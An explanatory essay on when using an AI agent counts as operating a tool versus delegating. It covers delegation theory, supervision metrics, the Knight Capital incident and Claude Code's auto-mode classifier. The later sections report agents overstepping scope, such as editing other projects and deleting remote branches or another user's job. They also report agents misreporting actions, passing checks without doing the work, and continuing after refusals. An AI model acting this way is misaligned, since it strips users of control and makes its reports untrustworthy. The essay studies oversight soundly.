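# Where operating an AI tool ends and delegating to an AI agent begins

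## What it means to operate a tool and to delegate a task

A person can operate an artificial intelligence (AI) system or delegate to it. To *operate* a system is to choose or correct each step that matters as it happens, as a writer does when accepting or rejecting each suggested change to a letter. To *delegate* is to give the system a task and some authority over how to do it, as someone does when they tell it to sort an inbox and then go to lunch. People have operated most software, but they can also delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over several steps. A person can watch an agent work or leave it unattended for hours, and switching between the two may take only a single setting. The boundary between operating and delegating affects how people should supervise agents, which actions should need permission,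 and who is responsible for any damage.

### What an agent is

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who collects definitions of it, traces the problem back to at least the 1990s. While at a conference held by the AI company Anthropic, he complained that every talk used the word dozens of times and none explained it. Hannah Moran, of Anthropic, then offered a definition in a workshop: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, acknowledges the lack of an agreed definition and defines an agent, for its own purposes, as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. Neither definition mentions independence, so a system can count as an agent even if a person approves everything it does.

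*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to a language model, a system that generates text in reply to text. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control then goes back to the user. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and often the main product is the changed files on the user's machine, while the final message is only a notice of the changes.

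A person can intervene in this loop between the model's request for a tool call and the program's execution of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops there by default and waits for the user to approve each action. Anthropic reports that users can also switch on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without waiting for approval. The same model can run either way, so the presence of an agent doesn't by itself show whether someone is operating or delegating. A programmer who reads and approves every command is operating the agent, but may be delegating to it a minute later after switching on auto-approve.

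Agents change how much of a task a person can hand over. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents and online platforms, compares them with conventional tools. A search engine returns links and a browser extension may alter how a page looks, but the user still decides on each transaction and carries it out. An agent with access to the user's account can compare offers, fill in forms, draft messages and coordinate a series of these steps. Its authority is derivative, since it acts for the account holder and only within the account holder's permission. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the files in which people on the code-hosting site GitHub configure their agents, describes the same shift for workers, who go from performing each step to supervising a sequence of them. It also notes that a configuration file records that someone has built AI into the way a task gets done, whereas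 a chat transcript rarely reveals whether the person handed the task off or merely had help with it.

### What passes to the agent

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what, in which authority, responsibility and accountability pass along with the task. Splitting a job into parts and assigning them is not enough. In ordinary usage, authority is the right to make certain choices, responsibility is the duty to get the task done, and accountability means having to answer for the outcome. The definition also calls for clear roles, boundaries and intent, and some mechanism for trust between the parties. Very simple jobs fall outside it, because handing work to a subroutine (a small fixed piece of a program) requires little of this. At the other extreme, the paper places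 agents with full autonomy, which are free to pursue any number of sub-goals without checks or permissions.

The definition from Tomašev and colleagues is a proposal for how delegation ought to work, and it fits present practice less well. A user who tells a coding agent to fix a bug transfers authority at once, but it is much less clear whether responsibility and accountability are transferred too, because a program doesn't pay damages or lose a job. Tomašev and colleagues would address this with contracts, financial stakes that an agent forfeits for bad work, and records of reputation, none of which comes with an ordinary coding agent. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition, in which the user transfers only the authority to carry out the task. They add that the user also grants discretion, intentionally or not, since an instruction such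 as "fix a piece of code" leaves open how to do so. The narrower definition is closer to what people do today. It also leaves open the question of who is responsible, which the fuller definition comes close to answering in advance.

Tomašev and colleagues draw on an account of delegation that is almost three decades older. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, wanted a theory of delegation because the usual notion of a software agent, as something that does a task on somebody's behalf, already assumed delegation. They also thought that autonomy should be defined through kinds and levels of delegation. Falcone and Castelfranchi set the theory out again a year later in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. In their account, A delegates to B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it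 in A's own plan. The object of delegation is a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is the action and g is the state of the world that it brings about.

The weakest form needs no agreement at all. Someone who leaves the snow on a shared path because a neighbor always clears it has delegated the clearing, in this sense, without a word to the neighbor. Falcone and Castelfranchi list what has to be true of A:

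- A wants the result.
- A believes that B is able to produce it.
- A believes that B will do so in time.
- A prefers to get it through B.
- A makes getting it through B a goal.
- A makes it a goal not to do the job personally.

The first four conditions amount to trust, and the last two to a decision to rely on it. Strict delegation adds a request and an acceptance, so that both sides know of the reliance and B is committed to A. People dispute whether a language model can believe or commit to anything, but the conditions on A's side can hold regardless, and Falcone and Castelfranchi allow this basic level of delegation to something without a mind.

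Their theory also separates performing an action from checking it. When A hands an action to B, the job of verifying that it succeeded can stay with A or go to B, a third party, or nobody. All four occur with coding agents. The programmer may read the new code, the agent may run its own tests, a second model may review the work, or the programmer may accept it unread. So two people can delegate the same task in the same words and keep very different amounts of control.

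Falcone and Castelfranchi expected a good agent to use initiative, within a range that runs from closed delegation, where the client specifies every action, to open delegation, where the client names only a result. They wanted "a real collaborator, not a simple tool", which might do more than the client asked or replace a poor plan with a better one. They also recognized that a more capable and autonomous agent is more likely to produce something the client didn't expect. Mittal and colleagues, who catalogued complaints about agents from Reddit posts, count going beyond the requested scope as a failure. The same behavior can be what Falcone and Castelfranchi called "overhelp" in 1999. Which name fits depends on what the client wanted, and the instruction may not have stated that.

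### The debate of 1997

Well before language models, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated at two 1997 conferences whether people should hand tasks to software at all (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*). Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces with rapid, incremental and reversible actions and immediate feedback. His example was FilmFinder, a program that shows 1,500 films as dots on a chart. The user drags sliders for length or popularity, the display changes within a tenth of a second, and titles appear once fewer than 25 films remain. Shneiderman argued that people who can see and predict what the system does are willing to take responsibility for their decisions.

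Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, answered that this could not last, because computers now connected people to a vast and changing network, their users were less and less expert, and a person with too much to do eventually has to delegate. The software agents that Maes had in mind learn a user's preferences, take initiative and keep running while the user does something else. One of them, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9, sell within two months and lower the price only near the deadline. Maes accepted that delegating meant giving up some control, and compared it to leaving a car with a mechanic without caring exactly how it gets fixed.

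Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the debate format suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, said that users must never feel out of control, and had concentrated on uses in which a mistake does little harm, such as a badly chosen web page. Shneiderman conceded that algorithms under the hood can adjust a car's engine when the driver presses the gas pedal, as long as they do not interfere with the driver's ability to predict the car. An operator, then, does not have to choose every step, but should choose roughly those whose results they could not otherwise predict. By that test, the driver is operating the car, but the owner of the CD is not operating Kasbah, which chooses the buyer, the price and the time of sale while the owner is elsewhere.

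Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, studied a modern version of the choice with 73 undergraduates, who completed sixteen small tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. One group had only the graphical interface, another also had an AI assistant, and a third had both and was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Students with the assistant clicked, scrolled and changed pages less, but they finished no faster. They also did not avoid using it for riskier operations such as deletion. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much students used the assistant.

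Each task was a single operation, and after the assistant acted, the application jumped to the affected page so that the student could see the result. Using the assistant was therefore close to pressing a button by typing a sentence. Maes's case for agents rested on the time a person gains by going away, and these students had no occasion to leave, so the findings do not settle that case.

### One agent at four settings

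A coding agent can cover the whole range, from helping a person type to working unattended overnight. Four settings will serve as reference points.

| Setting | What the agent does | What the programmer does |
|---|---|---|
| Line completion | Suggests the rest of a line of code | Accepts or ignores it with a keystroke |
| Approved edits | Proposes changes to files, one at a time | Reads each change and permits or refuses it |
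| An hour alone | Edits files and runs programs without asking | Reads the result at the end of the hour |
| Overnight, with the right to publish | Works until morning and may release the new version to the software's users | Finds out in the morning what has already gone out |

Few people would dispute how to classify the ends of this table. A programmer who accepts a suggested line is operating a tool, and at that setting the system is barely an agent. A programmer who goes to bed while the software is allowed to publish itself has delegated. The middle is harder to classify because a person who approves edits permits every change, yet the agent may have worked out the plan behind them. A person can also set out to delegate and end up operating. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who babysits most of an agent's actions because it departs from the request so often, and who finds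 that this takes several times longer than doing the job alone.

Three measures could locate the line between operating a tool and delegating a task. *Attention latency* is how long it takes a person to notice an action, understand it and be able to intervene, counted from when the agent takes or proposes it. *Discretion* is the set of choices about goals, means and limits that the instruction leaves to the system. *Reversibility* is how far someone can undo an action's effects, at what cost and within what time. But the difference may only be one of degree, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests with its five levels.

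All three measures shift between the top of the table and the bottom, but they can vary independently. Tomašev and colleagues list autonomy, monitoring and reversibility as separate properties of a delegated task. If the agent spends its hour alone on a copy of the code that the programmer can throw away, the programmer is absent and the agent has a free hand, but nothing is lost if the work is bad. If the programmer approves a single command that deletes a live database, the programmer is watching and the agent has almost no discretion, but the deletion may be impossible to undo. Users seem to make similar distinctions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of people's preferences for agents in life and work, found that participants judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely humans should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should make the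 consequential decisions.

Which measure is right matters a good deal in practice, because supervision designed for an operator assumes that somebody is watching when a mistake happens. After delegation, that person may see only the result. In a survey of 73 experienced users, Mittal and colleagues found that the failures people rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

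When an agent should ask for approval also depends on the line between operating and delegating. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave a general-purpose agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to others. They regretted unauthorized actions more than wrong output. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start to approve them by habit, so asking about everything doesn't solve the problem.

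In 1997, Shneiderman called blame the central issue. He insisted that programmers or operators cause computer failures, never the computer, and Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents. That is easy to apply to a programmer who read a bad change and approved it, but harder to apply to the programmer who slept through the night and chose only the instruction, the permissions and the time of the next check. Tomašev and colleagues describe a worse position, in which a human expert has no meaningful control over the outcome and an organization keeps them in the chain only to absorb the liability.

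## The view that attention draws the line

On the attention view, a person operates a system while they can notice an action, understand it and stop it before it takes effect. If their attention latency, the time they need to do this, is longer than the time before the action takes effect, they have delegated the action, even if they are sitting in front of the screen. A programmer who approves changes one at a time is operating the system because they can refuse a bad change before it reaches any file, but one who leaves it running for an hour has delegated the changes made in that time.

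A designer can change either of these times. A command that deletes a file takes effect within milliseconds, while an email takes effect after ten minutes if the mail program holds it that long. An approval gate, where the system must stop until a person or another system permits the next action, extends the time to effect for as long as the person likes.

### Why timing might matter most

The main argument for the view is that a person controls an action only if they can make a difference to it. If a program finishes before anyone could respond, the outcome is the same whether its user is watching or asleep. The user can still affect the instruction, the permissions and what happens next, but so can someone who has delegated a task. A narrow instruction doesn't change this, because a program that follows rigid rules can also act before anyone stops it. A good backup doesn't either, because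 it lets the user repair damage but not prevent it.

The view applies to single actions, not whole machines. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure many times a second, faster than a driver can follow. The driver delegates this pulsing but still operates the car, because a driver can attend to steering and slowing down.

A camera is a harder case for the attention view. Its shutter opens and closes before anyone could intervene, yet nobody would say that the photographer has delegated the picture. A defender of the view can use Shneiderman's point about predictability to reply that the photographer knew what the button would do and could have chosen not to press it. Someone who tells an agent to clean up a folder could also have chosen not to, but they don't know which files it will delete, so they need a chance to stop each deletion.

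### Neglect time and fan-out

Roboticists had to measure attention well before anyone supervised a coding agent. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, asked how much work a robot does per unit of human attention. They imagined a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. It drives in a given compass direction until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits for a new direction. Its effectiveness is its speed toward the target, which on average falls the longer the robot goes without attention.

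*Neglect time* is how long a person can leave the machine alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get it going properly again. Olsen and Goodrich mostly wrote of "interaction effort", because much of it is thought and hard to time, but in most cases the two are close. The share of a person's time that one robot takes up is the interaction time divided by the sum of both times. For a car with a human driver, neglect time is almost zero and the share is close to one. *Fan-out*, the number of machines that one person can supervise at once without their performance falling, is the inverse of that share:

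fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose an agent works well alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. Fan-out is (9 + 1) / 1 = 10. While the first agent works alone, the person can give a minute to each of nine others and return to the first just as it needs help again.

Real supervisors fall short of this. Olsen and Goodrich divided interaction into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as a command. They thought working out the situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots, and would take more effort as robots were added. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, pointed out that the formula assumes an ideal operator, who switches from robot to robot in sequence and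 meets no false alarms.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for people who supervise several drones. A drone may wait while its operator gets their bearings, while other drones are ahead of it in the queue, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. They added this waiting time to the interaction time:

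fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With no waiting, the answer is still 9 / 1 + 1 = 10. One minute of waiting lowers it to 5.5, and two minutes lower it to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. In their simulations, waiting cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest source of delay was the operator's loss of awareness of what was going on. Capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions.

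Fan-out can exceed the number of agents that a person can operate. In the ideal case with ten agents, the person sees each one once every ten minutes. A mistake made just after the person turns away goes unseen for nine minutes, and the average is four and a half. If the agents' actions take effect at once, the person is operating at most one agent at any moment and delegating to the other nine, even if all ten do good work. Neglect time describes how long performance holds up, which may have little to do with how soon a mistake does harm. The robot in the field stops at a tree, so a late supervisor loses only time. A robot that kept pushing against the tree would have the same neglect time if its progress stopped at the same moment, but the supervisor's delay would do more harm.

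### Taking back the wheel

In automated cars, the two times are close together. A car that drives itself on a highway may signal the driver to take over when it meets something it cannot handle. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) gathered 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. The mean take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, and the means of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 120 kilometers per hour, a car travels about 90 meters in 2.7 seconds.

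Take-over time is usually measured up to the moment the driver first steers, brakes or takes hold of the wheel, which can happen before they understand what is happening on the road. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, used a driving simulator to compare warnings given 5 and 7 seconds before a hazard. Drivers with the shorter warning decided faster but generally responded worse. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after control returned to them. Attention latency includes the time it takes to understand the situation, so the average take-over time of 2.7 seconds is best read as a lower bound on it.

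The variation in takeover time between drivers matters as much as the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. With a ten-second warning, some of those drivers would be in control in time and others would not. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking at another task, and less time when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual.

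None of these numbers applies directly to software agents. A driver who looks up sees the road at once, whereas a programmer who returns to an agent may have to read several pages to learn what it has been doing. This suggests longer delays, but the driving studies cannot show how much longer.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US stock-trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, even though staff were at work and had warnings in their inboxes. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new code to only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held an old function that no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

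Knight's staff were slow to notice the error, understand it and stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and people generally did not read them. Once trading began, the staff misjudged the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function there as well. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders.

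The case suits the attention view because the router followed fixed rules and had no real discretion. The people at Knight therefore lost control because they acted too late, not because they had granted it wide authority. The case also shows that the answer depends on whether one counts each trade or the whole series as the action. Nobody could have caught a particular trade, but a person with a working off switch could have ended the series. At the average rate of loss, about $10 million a minute, stopping the router after two minutes would have saved most of the money.

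### An army of agents

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to attention in a company that has built its work around agents. They found that by August 2026, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. They concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what the agents could produce.

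The ratio of six to one does not mean that each employee can supervise six agents at once. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the calculation leaves out any wait longer than 30 minutes and assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), adds that the total includes subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job. One instruction can therefore start many agents whose hours all count, and an agent that works through the evening adds hours when its user may not be supervising anything.

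*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), titled after an employee's description of the job, reported that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for human input. Unlike the waiting time in the drone formula, this figure includes hours when people were away, so it doesn't measure how long a request waits for a busy person. A session left open from six in the evening until nine the next morning adds fifteen hours of waiting, though no one was overloaded. While an agent waits, it sits idle, but its user still decides what happens next. The risk to control lies in the other 20% of the time, when the agents were acting.

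The volume of output gives a clearer sign of how much people can follow. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. Much of this output is probably not worth reading, so the estimate doesn't prove that anyone missed something important. But an engineer who read for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of it, so the engineer has to choose what to look at or let a program choose.

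Employees have responded by building ways to supervise agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", such as writing plans for groups of agents, monitoring them and having one agent review another, rose from 10% to 22%. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account, dates the rise to between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The measure is fairly rough because, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, an automatic classifier judged 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Some of this work helps people notice problems sooner. But if a second agent catches the first one's mistakes and no person could have done so in time, on the attention view the employee has delegated the checking along with the task.

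### Designing for slow attention

If timing separates operating from delegating, designers should decide how often someone must check on an agent by how soon its actions take effect. Suppose an agent's emails wait ten minutes before they go out, and a person needs three minutes to read one and cancel it. The person must then check at least every seven minutes. If the emails go out at once, no one can check often enough to stop them, so the designer has to add a delay or an approval step, or accept that the user is delegating.

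Olsen and Goodrich noted that simply slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Slowing down is a poor choice if the robot has to arrive quickly, but it may be a good one if the robot's job is to study the trees along the way. Similarly, a ten-minute delay is probably acceptable for an agent that drafts replies to complaints, but it is too long for one that blocks attacks on a network.

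Alerts can shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, if they reach the right person in the right order. Olsen and Goodrich compared three ways to direct a supervisor's attention. Showing each robot in turn takes no effort, but a guard may miss a fast intruder while the screen shows another camera. Letting the supervisor choose takes more effort as the number of robots grows. Ranking the robots automatically works only if the ranking is good. For example, a system that prioritizes movement will keep showing a guard moving trees on a windy night.

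A good ranking can help a great deal. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, simulated 100 robots that shared a few human supervisors. Their method scored robots by whether they were stuck, how uncertain they were and how likely they were to fail, then sent help to those with the highest scores. It also set a minimum length for each intervention so that supervisors did not constantly switch between robots. The fleet got up to 8.8 times as much return on human effort as under the methods they compared. However, their model assumed that all supervisors act alike, so the result is better evidence of where to send help than of how fast a tired or distracted person would respond.

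Coding agents seem to lack such a ranking. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who ask for help with the same urgency whether they need a juice box opened or are bleeding. Knight's emails had the opposite fault, because nothing marked them as urgent. Even after a perfect alert, a person still has to work out what has happened.

A limit on the number of agents per person should allow for times when several need help at once. If each agent needs one minute of help within five minutes of raising an alarm, one person can help only five in time when the alarms come at the same moment. If alarms are rare and unrelated, that person might safely supervise many more than five. Crandall and Cummings (2007) assumed independent tasks in their work on robot teams, but agents that run on the same model or edit the same code may well fail together. The limit then has to depend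 on how many can fail at once, which may be all of them.

In some systems no person can react in time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that groups of agents can produce. The remedy is an automatic stop, such as a cap on spending, deletions or messages, beyond which the system halts until a person restarts it. Knight had a number for such a cap but no mechanism to enforce it. Setting a cap limits how much can happen before anyone looks, but it does not make the person who sets it an operator of the actions below it. The designer also has to decide how the system should stop, because a car that stops in a fast lane, or an agent that stops halfway through moving a database, may cause the harm the stop was meant to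 prevent.

### Absent in the chair, present from afar

Someone may sit in front of an agent's commands as they scroll by, with a finger near the stop key, while thinking about lunch. Nothing prevents this person from stopping the agent, but if that were enough to make them an operator, a dozing driver would be one too. It is better to go by the time people really take to respond, distraction included, as the driving studies did. The distracted person is then delegating any action that takes effect before their attention returns. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading is also delegating, even though they had all the time they needed.

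That answer seems right, but it makes the line harder to find. A person may switch between operating and delegating several times an hour without anyone being able to see it. Olsen and Goodrich conceded that without "mind probe" technology they could not tell whether a user was concentrating or daydreaming. An employer could send test alarms and record how often people respond in time, but would learn only a probability. Someone who would catch nine out of ten bad actions is operating on most occasions and delegating on the rest, but doesn't know on which occasions they are delegating.

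A slow agent with wide latitude is a harder case for this view. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Suppose one of them does the purchasing for a small charity. Each morning it proposes one order and places it a day later unless the manager objects. The manager reads every proposal within an hour. Attention latency is one hour and the time to effect is twenty-four, so on the attention view the manager is operating the agent. But the agent has worked out what the charity needs, which suppliers to compare and what counts as good value, and most people would say the manager has delegated the purchasing.

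A defender could reply that the manager operates the orders and delegates the search, just as a driver operates the car and delegates the pulsing of the brakes. That is consistent, but the search decides most of what matters, and the manager's quick reading has little effect on it. The manager can refuse any order in the morning, but has no occasion to notice a cheaper supplier that the agent never mentioned. The defender could also say that the manager doesn't understand an order without knowing the alternatives, so true attention latency includes the days it would take to look into them. That gives the expected answer, but only by measuring the agent's discretion (how much it has decided) instead of the manager's speed.

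## The view that discretion draws the line

On the discretion view, a person delegates whenever their instruction leaves the system real choices about goals, means or limits, even if they watch it closely. The charity manager who reads every proposed order within an hour has still delegated the purchasing, because the agent picks the suppliers and decides what counts as good value. If the manager had instead told it to order twelve boxes of a particular paper from a particular shop every Monday, they would have made every choice that matters in advance, and would be operating the agent even if they rarely looked at it.

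The argument for this view starts from the limits of watching an agent work. A person who refuses a proposal, like the charity manager, still doesn't learn of a better one. They also have to judge whether each step is good, and a loose instruction may give them nothing to judge it against. Two programmers might watch identical screens, with equal time to press stop. One has told the agent to rename a variable in three files, and will notice at once if it opens a fourth. The other has told it to tidy up the code. Each change may look reasonable, and this programmer may realize only at the end that they wanted something else.

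The discretion view also easily explains why using a simple camera counts as operating a tool, which is hard to explain on the attention view. The shutter moves too fast for anyone to intervene, but the photographer has already chosen the subject, the framing and the moment, so no important decision is left to the camera.

### Closed and open delegation

Falcone and Castelfranchi call delegation closed when it fixes the steps and open when it fixes only the goal. "Delete the branches named test-1 and test-2" is a closed instruction (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code). "Clean up old branches" is open because the agent has to decide what counts as old and which branches to delete.

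Falcone and Castelfranchi call both of these delegation. But under the discretion view, which uses their distinction, a person starts to delegate only when the instruction leaves something important undecided.

An instruction can also leave open when to act. "Restart the server if it uses more than 90% of its memory" gives the exact condition, but "Restart the server if necessary" leaves the agent to decide what would make a restart necessary and whether that has happened. An agent that runs for weeks may get many instructions like the second.

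An agent given an open task has to search for a plan, apply it and sometimes choose between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish between agents that may only execute a given plan, agents that may make their own plan and agents that may set their own goals. A coding agent told to fix a bug makes its own plan.

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that clients often cannot give closed instructions because they don't know enough about the situation to specify the steps. A programmer who has 200 branches and can't remember which are still in use cannot list the ones to delete, and may want an agent for that reason.

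Discretion creates a risk of overhelp, and the agent may even drop the request to serve an interest that the client hadn't considered. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most clients to welcome such help but describe two sources of conflict. The agent's change may interfere with the client's other plans or fail to work as the agent expects. Or the agent may not be entitled to make the change, even if it's an improvement.

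### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a related distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss who approves what others propose can have formal authority without real authority.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate consider several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Some are bad enough that nobody would pick one blindly. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks the project that is best for the boss. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes a personal favorite, and the boss approves it for fear of choosing something worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before subtracting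 the cost of investigating, the boss can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

where B is the profit from the boss's favorite project and α is the fraction of that profit that the subordinate's favorite brings on average. The closer α is to 1, the better their interests match.

Suppose the charity manager looks into the suppliers for one order in ten (E = 0.1), and the agent has good information nine times in ten (e = 0.9). The manager really decides 10% of the orders. The agent decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, although the manager approves those too, and the remaining 9% never get placed. If α is 0.8, the charity gets 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.8, or about 75% of the value it would get if the manager knew everything.

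The model also explains why a sensible person checks a good agent less. The boss's gain from being informed is (1 − αe)B, which in this example is 0.28B. If α and e both rise to 0.95, it falls to about 0.1B. If the manager then stops looking into suppliers, real authority passes to the agent. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgent decisions have the same effect. When a manager is short of attention, an agent can therefore gain discretion that its instructions didn't give it.

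Part of Aghion and Tirole's model fits software badly. Their subordinates gain personally from their favorite projects and investigate harder when the boss is less likely to overrule them, which is one reason to give them formal authority. A language model has no obvious stake in which shop sells the paper. But the point about approval holds even without a conflict of interest, because an approver who knows only what the agent reports is still leaving the choice to the agent.

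### Permission and scope

An agent's permissions determine what it can technically do. Its *scope* is the set of actions the person has authorized. A cleaner with a key to a house can open every drawer in it, but having the key doesn't authorize the cleaner to do so.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same gap when they interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' requests for permission. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed other projects too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and rewrote the README, the page that introduces a project. Both agents did more than they were asked to do, though neither had necessarily bypassed a technical barrier.

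A third practitioner refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. As Salerno and colleagues point out, "no" can rule out a single action or the whole approach. Someone who won't let an agent read a file of passwords probably doesn't want it to find the password somewhere else either, but clicking "deny" doesn't record that.

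Practitioners seem to care about both permission and scope. In a follow-up survey, 81.3% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request with clearly bounded access, and 67.3% said they were less likely to grant one that didn't fit the task. These answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, so they are better evidence of what practitioners value than of how carefully they check. Fit with the task is harder to write into a settings file than bounded access is, because the same command may be right for one task and wrong for another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of safety filters, accounts for this by placing each of its 50 scenarios in four authorization contexts.

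Complaints about scope are common but not the most common. Mittal and colleagues sorted the failures that Reddit users described between January 2025 and June 2026 into 23 categories and seven groups. An automatic classifier found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 of the 163,487 posts.

| Group | A typical complaint | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | The agent runs on long after it stops making progress | 29.0% |
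| Adherence failure | It ignores an explicit instruction or departs from an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports an action that it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary failure | It acts on things outside the task | 15.7% |
| Social norm violation | It flatters the user or sounds surer than it should | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | It reveals data to people who shouldn't have it | 2.5% |
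| Deceptive optimization | It passes a check without doing what the check was for | 1.9% |

Autonomy boundary failures bear most directly on scope. In nearly half of them (7.5% of all instances), the agent worked on something outside the task. In others, it took consequential actions without asking (4.2%) or asked when it should have gone ahead (1.2%).

The shares show which failures prompt people to post, and these differ from the failures that happen most. When Mittal and colleagues showed their 73 survey participants concrete scenarios, the failures that participants had most often experienced bore almost no relation to the Reddit ranking.

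Users complained more often that an agent had ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%) than that it had strayed outside the task, which suggests that stating a limit is not enough. But adherence failures fell from about 31% of reports to 21% over the 18 months, so agents may be getting better at respecting stated limits. If so, unstated limits would become the larger part of the problem.

### Auto mode

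Anthropic has tried to automate judgments about scope. In March 2026 it released auto mode for Claude Code (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), which replaces the human approver with a classifier, a second model that checks actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites as the reason that people were accepting 93% of permission prompts anyway. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default on most of its plans for individuals and teams.

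The classifier's instructions come close to a definition of scope. The user's request establishes what the agent may do, and whatever the agent chooses on its own "is unauthorized until the user says otherwise". Two cases adapted from Anthropic's incident log show what this rule would block:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". It listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.
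- A user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, a group of computers that run people's programs, took the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else.

In both cases the user had asked for the goal but hadn't authorized the agent to choose a particular target based on a vague description.

The rule would stop all useful work if it applied to every action, since an agent that fixes a bug chooses nearly every line it writes. Anthropic therefore sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with whatever the user has approved in advance. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control, a system that keeps earlier versions. The classifier checks only the third tier, which includes shell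 commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode is not a pure test of discretion, because it lets the agent choose freely where a bad choice does little harm and checks for authority only where a bad choice might do more.

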